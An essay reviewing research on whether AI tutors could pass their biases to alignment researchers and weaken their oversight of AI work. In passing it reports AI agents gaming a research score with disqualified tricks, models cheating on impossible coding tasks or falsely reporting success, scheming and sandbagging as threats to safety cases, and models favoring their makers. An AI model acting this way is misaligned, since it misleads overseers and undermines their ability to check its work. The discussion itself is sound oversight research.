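Much of the difference probably comes from how often the AI gave its opinion. The fictitious medical AI labeled every sample, and the face classifier gave 300 judgments in a row. The covert chatbot discussed its topic only when the conversation allowed it, and some of the forecasters may never have asked a chatbot anything.

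Participants in the laboratory experiments were also new to the task. They had learned the tissue rule minutes earlier and had no other reason to believe it. Someone with a view on economic policy may have formed it over years, from many sources, and one more argument may not change it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Language models could substantially raise or lower belief in it, with no consistent advantage for the true side. A later correction reversed the false beliefs, however, so unsettled opinions may be easy to correct as well as easy to mislead. Existing opinions can also change, since one open conversation shifted views on the economic policy by 21 points.

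Many of the tissue participants went along with the AI even though they had a clear rule to check it against, because a rule protects only people who keep applying it. The rule may have helped them recover, though. In the second experiment, the error rate fell by about half once the label was no longer there to distract them from the sample.

Outside feedback seems to help more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive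 in that case, which means people couldn't tell which one was reliable just by talking to it. Metaculus forecasters eventually get this kind of feedback, because every question closes with an answer.

Questions of taste have no correct answer to learn, and people may not even argue about them with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

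Of the possible explanations, trust in the source has the most mixed support. In the first two tissue experiments, people who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and accurate, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who has accepted an AI's answers will think it was right more often. In the third experiment the correlation was close to zero, although people followed the AI just as much. Other studies do suggest that the source matters. Glickman and Sharot changed how much people learned from a partner by changing only its label, and Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Trust probably increases the effect, but people don't seem to need much of it to pick up a bias.

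### Which case a novice resembles

A novice alignment researcher seems more like the participants in the tissue study than the forecasters or the voters. She is learning a new skill, hears the tutor's judgments constantly and openly, and has good reason to think it knows more than she does. On open research questions, she also has no outside feedback to correct the tutor.

But unlike the tissue participants, she often won't have a clear rule. Even experienced researchers' taste can shift over time, and a novice's is unlikely to be steadier. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 57 researchers rated the same ideas twice. Their second ratings were higher and agreed only moderately with the first.

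The closest evidence on research judgment comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), in which 50 professional analysts received a data set, an AI coding agent and a policy question. The analysts had to make four decisions about how to do the analysis, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent favored. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When they justified their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

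The agent was present when the analysts made their decisions, so the 86% measures deference. Nobody tested whether they would make the same choices on a new data set without it. But their justifications suggest how people who defer to an agent could keep its bias when they work alone. Someone who has defended a method as her own, with arguments she finds convincing, has reason to use it again. These analysts were also experienced, and a novice would have fewer competing reasons to draw on.

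A novice would probably keep a smaller part of her tutor's bias than the 45% to 87% in the tissue experiments, though nobody has measured how much smaller. The medical AI was wrong every time on one recognizable kind of sample, which made its error easy to learn. The bias of a tutor that picks AI work 70% of the time, across texts that differ in many other ways, would be much harder to learn. The novice would also read papers by people and argue with colleagues, whereas the tissue participants had nobody else to learn from. And she might not review a real safety argument for a year.

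None of these studies taught people to prefer AI work. The biases concerned tissue, faces, dots, jobs and policies rather than authorship. Extending the results to self-preference is therefore a conjecture, and it assumes that a student can pick up the bias without knowing who wrote her examples. She couldn't learn the rule "AI work is better", but she could learn that good arguments have a certain structure or tone, which she can see, just as the tissue participants could see the proportion of dark cells.

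If so, she would keep a taste for certain features of a text, and she would favor a human colleague's writing that had them as readily as a model's. How far this would lead her to favor AI work depends on how reliably those features distinguish it from human work.

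## AI-typical reasoning and research styles

A feature is AI-typical if it is more common in language-model output than in human work. This doesn't necessarily make it bad. Correct spelling, for example, is AI-typical in school essays. A student who prefers an AI-typical feature tends to favor AI work, and how much depends partly on how much of the work they review comes from AI.

Suppose a reviewer has learned to like research ideas that connect separate lines of work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found this motivation in 12.1% of human ideas and in 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas, depending on the model. If AI wrote half the proposals she reviews, and half of its proposals had this motivation, AI would have written about 80% of the proposals she likes. If AI wrote only a tenth of the proposals she reviews, it would have written about a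 third of those she likes. She would favor AI work in both cases without asking who wrote it, but when AI work is rare, most of the authors who benefit would be human.

### Choice of problem

Chen, Zhao and Cohan started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. With a model's help, they extracted each paper's main idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and proposed their own ideas. GPT-5.4-mini classified all the ideas by why they seemed worth pursuing and what kind of method they used. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

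The table also compares the main verbs in one-sentence summaries of the ideas, for which the researchers used only two of the models.

| Feature of the idea | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Main verb "integrate" | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Main verb "replace" | 9.13% | 0.92% |
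| Main verb "decouple" | 2.33% | 0.21% |

People more often changed one specific part of an existing method, while models more often joined methods together. To measure how varied the motivations were, the researchers calculated

spread = −(1/log₂ 7) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of ideas with motivation i. The spread is 1 if all seven motivations are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same one. It was 0.93 for people and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models. When two of the models reasoned at length before answering, their spread fell further.

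Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas leaned toward connecting and combining, but they weren't necessarily vague. GPT-5.4-mini scored Claude slightly higher than the human authors at identifying the exact obstacle to overcome.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The models were given several papers and told to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect papers, although rewording the instructions had little effect. Each AI idea was also a first attempt, while the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, so a researcher's first ideas might look more like a model's.

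*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with the work researchers published in 2026. The AI proposals could draw on as wide a range of papers as the research community did, and took up its tasks and methods. But they reached only 18% of the human level at matching the community's ideas. This score measures how much the ideas resemble people's, so an AI with better ideas than the community's would also score badly.

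### Taste in experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how models and human experts design experiments. The model or expert described an experiment to a coding agent, read the results and decided what to try next. The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments this way. People also tended to change one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and so rarely dropped an idea midway.

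A lack of originality didn't distinguish the AI solutions from the human ones, although many people would expect it to be typical of AI. A model found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 AI solutions it examined, or in any of the human solutions.

Beyond measurements like these, the term "AI research style" is loosely defined. Researchers use "taste" for several skills. *TastyBench*, for example, separates strategic taste, which is about choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is about choosing how to approach it. A habit that seems typical of AI may also be specific to one model or one year.

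There is little evidence about alignment research in particular. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, but used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate the proposals, so the test can't show how AI proposals differ from human ones. It does show that human tastes differ. Anthropic looked for cases where people agreed, and still estimates that researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

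### Similar essays and similar thinking

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* reports an experiment on the structure of arguments. GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays under three instructions and wrote 1,375 of its own on the same two topics. GPT-5 then scored every essay from 1 to 5 on features such as how logically its parts connect.

The students' essays averaged 2.64 on that feature and the AI essays 4.11. Rewriting brought nearly every essay to about 4. When the researchers asked only for an improved essay, the least connected third rose from 2.09 to 4.07, and the most connected third from 3.49 to 4.12. The standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.22, so the variance fell by 78%.

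The essays became more varied, however, in how many viewpoints they covered and how well they combined them. Variance in depth of argument fell by about half when the researchers asked the model for a general improvement, but nearly doubled when they asked it to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. The developer of a tutor may therefore have some control over how uniform its students' work becomes.

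The experiment measured how essays change when a model rewrites them. No student took part in the rewriting, so the further claim that students come to think alike is conjecture. The measured result also depends on GPT-5's scores. If GPT-5 gives about a 4 to any essay with familiar connecting phrases, the scores would bunch together even if the logic of the essays still differed.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews a wider set of studies with a similar gap between evidence and conclusion. Several of these studies measured a loss of variety while people were using AI. In one, ChatGPT users came up with more ideas than people working without it, but the ideas were less varied. In another, Indian participants' essays on subjects such as their food were more like Americans' essays when they wrote with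 AI.

The review's claim about reasoning is more speculative. Many models solve problems by writing out a chain of explicit steps, and Sourati and colleagues worry that people will come to treat this as the correct way to reason and adopt it themselves. They cite no study that followed people long enough to see this happen, and they list the long-term effects as an open question. Their worry is close to premise 3 itself, so it can't count as evidence for that premise.

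### Whether AI reviewers favor AI papers

AI judges chose GPT-4's abstracts somewhat more often than people did, but an abstract is only a small part of a paper. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whole papers by simulating a conference. The researchers took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same keywords. The model that supplied the ideas for the AI papers also acted as the reviewers. It gave the AI papers 6.21 out of 10 on average and the human papers 5.94. The AI paper scored higher in 66% of the matched pairs and the human paper in 26%. Reviewers built on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba showed the same pattern.

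Nobody had run the experiments in the AI papers, which should have counted heavily against them. To save time, the researchers let the model predict its results and then write the paper around them. Human reviewers might have missed this too, but it means the papers can't have earned their scores on their evidence.

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare the papers in the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. People preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These percentages would fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgments, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the largest gaps also makes the AI reviewer look worse than it is, because a reviewer that errs at random will have made many of its biggest errors in those pairs. The check is evidence that the AI reviewer went wrong in extreme cases, but it doesn't show how often people would disagree with it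 across all 100 pairs.

A test of style gives stronger support. The researchers had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as much as the score gap between human and AI papers.

The AI reviewer also tended to give human papers lower scores when their abstracts used more words about problems such as risk, bias and limitations. AI papers with more of these words got higher scores, perhaps because they presented the problems in a more positive tone. These are correlations in a small sample, but they matter for alignment, where much of the best work explains what could go wrong. A tutor with the same tendency could teach a student that a good paper on risk sounds optimistic.

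### The same question at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from three real conferences. They estimated how much of each text came from a language model from the words it used, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR, the average ratings suggested that AI-assisted reviewers were especially kind to AI-assisted papers:

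| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Adjusted for research area, the extra kindness of AI-assisted reviews to AI-assisted papers was 0.376 points. But much of this came from comparing different papers. If the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews were better than those that got human reviews, they would score higher without any favoritism. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared AI-assisted and human ratings of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both. The extra kindness shrank to 0.096 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

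General leniency toward weak papers could explain the apparent favoritism that remained. AI-assisted reviewers rated weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviewers did, regardless of who wrote them, but were hardly more generous to good papers. In the researchers' breakdown by quality, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers were weak, compared with 28% of the human ones. Adding 0.45 points to every weak paper would therefore raise the average score of AI-assisted papers by about 0.11 points more than that of human papers. This difference would look like favoritism even if reviewers treated all weak papers alike.

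Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews without human involvement. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. A reviewer that always gave 6.5 would appear most lenient toward whichever group human reviewers rated lowest, which here was the AI-assisted papers. When the researchers looked only at accepted papers, GPT-4o's extra leniency toward AI-assisted ones disappeared.

These findings are compatible with LLM-REVal, partly because the AI-assisted papers at real conferences were mostly human research with some AI wording, whereas a model produced everything in the LLM-REVal papers, from the idea to the conclusions. A person also decided the score in most of the real reviews.

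If the AI papers in LLM-REVal really were worse than the human ones, leniency alone can't explain the result. Leniency can bring a weak paper's score close to a good one's, but it can't put the weak paper ahead, as happened in 66% of the pairs. Something else must then have favored the AI papers, and the polishing test suggests it was style. If the AI papers were as good as the human ones, there would be less to explain, but 15 extreme pairs aren't enough to tell whether they were.

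Both studies are worrying for an overseer who learns to review from such a model. She might pick up its preference for a polished style or learn to pass weak work. Much of the weak work she passed could come from AI even if she had no preference for AI.

### Confident wording

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined which stylistic features AI reviewers reward. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR papers in a more confident version and a more cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the cautious version of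 2.8%.

Writing that resembled a native speaker's made little difference, so these reviewers weren't rewarding every mark of status or polish.

Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions, such as "appears to", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Some of the penalty may be fair, because "this may reduce deception" is a weaker claim than "this reduces deception". Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to change only the tone, but it is hard to separate tone from content in a sentence like that. No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so it isn't clear whether human reviewers would have reacted differently.

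It is also unclear whether AI models typically use confident wording. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, Claude Haiku removed the word "perhaps" from a student's essay, but one edit doesn't show that it usually does this. An AI reviewer may also prefer a style that AI writers don't typically use. A student who learned a tutor's taste for confident wording would favor confident authors, human or AI, and might cut her own warnings to please the tutor.

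### When the AI's habits are better

The best argument against worrying about any of this is that a student might do well to pick up AI habits. Jaffe and Sherburn provide evidence for this from eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. They recruited 24 experts with relevant experience, at least two for each problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Everyone worked with the same coding agent and could use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialized chip. The measure of skill was

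compute multiplier = (hours the expert needed to reach a score) / (hours the model needed to reach it)

If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A student who learned to design experiments the way Opus 5.5 does could become a much better researcher, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

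This argument is strong for problems with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had seen their scores. But alignment researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, so their work is closer to the version without a score.

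The test also supplied the problems, so it doesn't show whether models can choose good ones. Evidence from political science suggests this is harder for them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE*, a post about the test of safety proposals, also notes that good taste on problems with checkable answers may not carry over to problems without them.

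A habit can also be efficient in one setting and harmful in another. Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments may have done little harm here, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose scoring had little random variation. But an alignment researcher might be testing whether some training makes a model slightly more likely to lie. If identical runs differ by more than the effect she is looking for, a single run could easily mislead her.

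### The method and its appearance

Even if the tutor's methods are better, a student could learn to reward work that appears to use them instead of learning to use them herself.

In one of TasteVal's methods, the researchers made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It then often wrote down numerical predictions of its results and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one, though the uncertainty range includes no improvement.

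A student might learn from this to make predictions before she sees a result and to change her mind when they fail. She might instead learn that good reports contain a list of predictions, and approve a report whose author added the list after seeing the result. Such a list might well help with a reviewer that reads only the report, but it would not have helped in TasteVal, where performance on hidden test data determined the score.

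She could easily learn both lessons, which would make her a better researcher and a worse overseer. Signs of care are useful when they take work, because then only careful people produce them. They become much less useful once a model can add them to any report with almost no effort. The LLM-REVal papers are an extreme example, since they looked like experimental research but involved no experiments.

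An exam in research skills could miss her habit of trusting appearances, which would show only when she judged someone else's work.

### A field with one good style

Even if every student learned the better method and none mistook its appearance for the method itself, the field could lose something if they all worked the same way. Sourati and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that collective decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available.

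An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen in research. Five researchers are working on the same problem. The best approach has a 30% chance of solving it, and each of five other approaches has a 20% chance. If all five researchers use the best approach, and it works for all of them or none, the chance that anyone solves the problem is 30%. If each uses a different one of the other approaches, and these succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The group is then more than twice as likely to solve the problem, even though each researcher is less likely to succeed.

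The chance of success is highest, at 1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁴ or about 71%, when one researcher uses the best approach and the other four each use a different one. So the field gains when the first researcher learns from the tutor, but loses if all the others do too. In practice approaches overlap, so the loss would be smaller. Variety would also matter less if the best approach succeeded 90% of the time, because the mixture would then raise the chance only from 90% to about 96%.

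The same reasoning applies to finding dangers in AI systems. Researchers who all look for the same kinds of problem would tend to miss the same dangers, which would weaken oversight as well as slow research.

Human teachers also pass on their tastes, and research fields had fashions long before language models. But a professor usually trains a few dozen researchers, and students of different professors learn different things. One AI tutor could train most of a field, and using tutors from several developers might not restore that variety. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave models from Alibaba and DeepSeek the same earlier papers, the models' ideas were more similar to each other than either set was to the human idea.

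## Safety arguments and errors shared by overseer and AI

An overseer who has picked up an AI tutor's taste does harm only if that taste leads her to approve work she should have rejected (premise 4). The most important work she might review is a safety argument, a case that an AI system is safe enough to train further, use or release.

### What a safety argument has to show

Engineers usually call the argument and its evidence a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the practice to the nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings have since adopted it. A safety case covers one system for a particular purpose and setting, and engineers keep it up to date until they retire the system.

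Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons an argument could fail even if all its evidence is genuine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists several in a safety case for an advanced AI system. The case sets a risk target of 1 in 10,000 but doesn't derive it. Its tests of whether the model understands its own situation may measure something else, and they don't guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Part of the argument compares the AI with people, though an AI may use strategies that no person would. These unresolved defeaters don't necessarily invalidate the case, because it relies heavily on safeguards as well as on the claim that the model is incapable of serious harm.

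Gaps like these are harder to find than mistakes in code or mathematics. Software tests can show whether a program works, and a proof checker can verify each line of a proof. But a safety test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, so someone has to judge what it measures. The developer can't settle the question by releasing a possibly dangerous model to see what happens.

### Mistakes that survive review

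*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such judgments could go wrong without anyone noticing. In the plan it considers, each generation of AI agents does much of the research on whether the next one is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

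Safety arguments can go wrong when they infer how a model will behave in the world from what researchers can measure, such as honesty in a test. They can also go wrong when they treat related evidence as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a scheming model is safe. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every paper reach the wrong conclusion, the chance is at least 5%, even if each paper is sound on its own terms and states its uncertainty correctly.

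Human researchers also make such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment researchers might discover such a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

Errors in AI research will probably be harder to catch than errors in human research. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents built from the same model share assumptions, and they produce more work than reviewers can read carefully. Some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow.

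Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. An AI tutor could make an overseer better or worse at spotting this. She might know the odd habits of AI systems better than other reviewers do, or the file name might look normal to her because she learned from examples with similar names.

This account is mainly an argument, and its evidence about current models is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible. The results show that models produce misleading work, but they don't measure how often it would get past a reviewer who didn't know the answer.

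### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith is more optimistic, because he thinks people can evaluate most kinds of alignment research fairly well. He distinguishes three kinds by how people check the results:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score rises or falls | Reducing how often a model cheats on a test |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and further experiments | Studying when models learn to deceive |
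| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Identifying a new way in which AI could be dangerous |

He regards much of alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of telling good work from bad. Their record on conceptual questions is much weaker, as long disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Making a safety case is at least partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment about risk. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so the standard "as good as the top experts" depends on who chooses them.

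Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because she knows something about the professors who wrote it. She often has good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer. She may have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so she has to rely more on judging the work itself, and a taste learned from a tutor could mislead her when she does.

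Carlsmith hopes that AI can first automate the research that experiments can check, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research divides so neatly into these two kinds. Even an agent that only searches for bad behavior has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds. If later experiments reveal poor decisions, Carlsmith's plan could still work. If they don't, a biased overseer could approve flawed research well before anyone asks her to judge a whole safety case.

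### A problem with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment near the easy end of this range. The problem was how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. The measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score after training − weak model's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

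Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could score at most 80%. If the strong model scores 70% after the weak model trains it, the result is 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Recognizing this as a large improvement did not require good research taste.

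The score didn't remove the need for human judgment. One copy found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak model. Another found that it could run the programs it was supposed to assess and see whether they worked. Anthropic's researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results, which an overseer who looked only at the score would have counted as progress.

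The best method also worked well on new math tasks, scoring 0.94, but less well on programming tasks, where it scored 0.47. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea. The company chose the problem because it had one objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't. The score can't show that a result from two small models applies to systems smarter than people, so anyone basing a safety argument on this research would have to explain why it should.

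### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a human overseer and an AI reviewer both check a safety argument, and either can stop it. A flaw gets through only if both miss it. If they miss flaws at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Pr(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the overseer and the AI each miss 40% of flaws. If their misses are uncorrelated, they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of flaws. If the correlation is 0.5, they both miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28%. The overseer is still useful, since the AI alone would miss 40%, but she lowers the share of missed flaws by 12 percentage points instead of 24. If her misses were independent of the AI's, she would have to miss 70% of flaws, instead of 40%, for both to miss 28%.

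An AI tutor might raise both the overseer's skill and the correlation between her errors and the AI reviewer's. The table shows what happens to 100 flaws, of which the AI reviewer catches 60 and misses 40. The first row shows the overseer before training, with a correlation of zero, and the other rows use a correlation of 0.5.

| Flaws she misses | Flaws she catches among the AI's 60 catches | Flaws she catches among the AI's 40 misses | Flaws that get through |
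|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (before training) | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 | 48 | 12 | 28 |
| 30 | 53 | 17 | 23 |
| 25 | 56 | 19 | 21 |
| 17 | 59 | 24 | 16 |

An overseer who improved from missing 40 flaws to missing 25 would do much better on an exam. But she would catch 20 more flaws that the AI would also have caught and 5 fewer that only she could have caught, so more flaws would get through than before her training. To make up for the correlation between her errors and the AI's, she would have to cut her misses to about 17.

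However, the correlation can rise without more flaws getting through. Suppose the tutor teaches her to catch all 60 flaws that the AI catches and doesn't change her other abilities. She still catches 24 of the remaining 40, so 16 get through, as before. But the correlation is now about 0.53, because the AI also misses every flaw she misses.

Premise 4 therefore requires that the overseer has become worse at catching the errors the AI misses, not just that her judgments have come to resemble the AI's. In other words, q₀, the chance that people are right when the model is wrong, must have fallen. Training can cause this. In the tissue experiments, people who inherited the AI's bias made mistakes that people who had never used it rarely made. But if a tutor only adds to what a student can do, the pair would do no worse, however closely her judgments came to resemble the tutor's.

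### How much errors already overlap

The correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people's errors and models' errors is a more realistic starting point than zero. If the overseer and the AI each miss 40% of flaws, about 26% of flaws would then get past both. If a tutor raised the correlation to 0.60, the level between two models, about 30% would get past both. The overseer could make up for this by reducing her own miss rate from 40% to about 31%, which is much easier than reducing it to 17%.

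A good tutor might well achieve that, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that AI tutoring does more harm than good. These figures also combine different kinds of questions, and nobody has measured the correlation for alignment experts reviewing safety arguments.

An overseer and an AI can share some errors without either influencing the other, because certain cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two overseers who had never used an AI tutor would probably also miss many of the same flaws.

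Amoei and colleagues use an invented example to show how to measure shared errors in medicine. Out of 1,000 cases, only the doctor errs in 8%, only the model errs in 6%, and both err in 1.5%. The doctor's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in only 0.71% of cases. The example's 1.5% is 2.1 times that. The calculation requires a known correct answer, which an open question about AI safety doesn't have.

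People's errors become more similar to an AI's once they can see its opinion. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people judging the safety of robots' detailed plans recognized 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% when Claude Sonnet offered candidate answers, and 84.9% when Gemini divided up the task. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which incorrect advice from a model reduced doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. A doctor's opinion can also influence the model. In another trial they cite, a model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first.

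All of these studies measure help with the task at hand, not the lasting effect of lessons.

More AI reviewers would be a poor substitute for an independent person. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The researchers convert this correlation into an effective number of judges:

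effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / 2.12). On a harder set of safety questions, the individual models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

Better models don't seem to solve this problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared more of their errors than smaller, weaker ones did, and that models from different companies shared about as many as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, but it found more overlap within a company than between companies, and it attributes part of the pattern to shared design. Instructions may not help much either. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers tried to make a model's forecasting errors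 run opposite to people's, for example by asking it to reason against the human view. They succeeded in only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task.

How much independent people add to an AI's judgment depends on the task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, compared with 12.7% in the study by Shi and colleagues. People seem to add more on questions closer to a safety argument. In tasks about deceptive models, Shi and colleagues found relatively many cases where people were right and the AI was wrong. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people and AI systems reviewed research papers, and people raised about nine concerns per paper that no AI raised, on matters such as the paper's scope and motivation.

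### Whether models favor AI or their makers

An overseer and an AI might share a preferred conclusion as well as a style. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models defend the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Other models then scored how favorable each answer was, and the researchers adjusted for differences between models, stories, questions and graders.

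On this scale, 0 means a model treats its maker like any other company, and 1 means it is always entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to the others.

| Maker | Partiality toward the maker |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are statistically significant, and the other three are not. A user would have trouble noticing effects this small in a single conversation. For Anthropic's models, the difference corresponds to about 0.2 points on the graders' five-point scale.

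Finke and Casper don't know what made the models partial. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. The models might also have developed the tendency without such training. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

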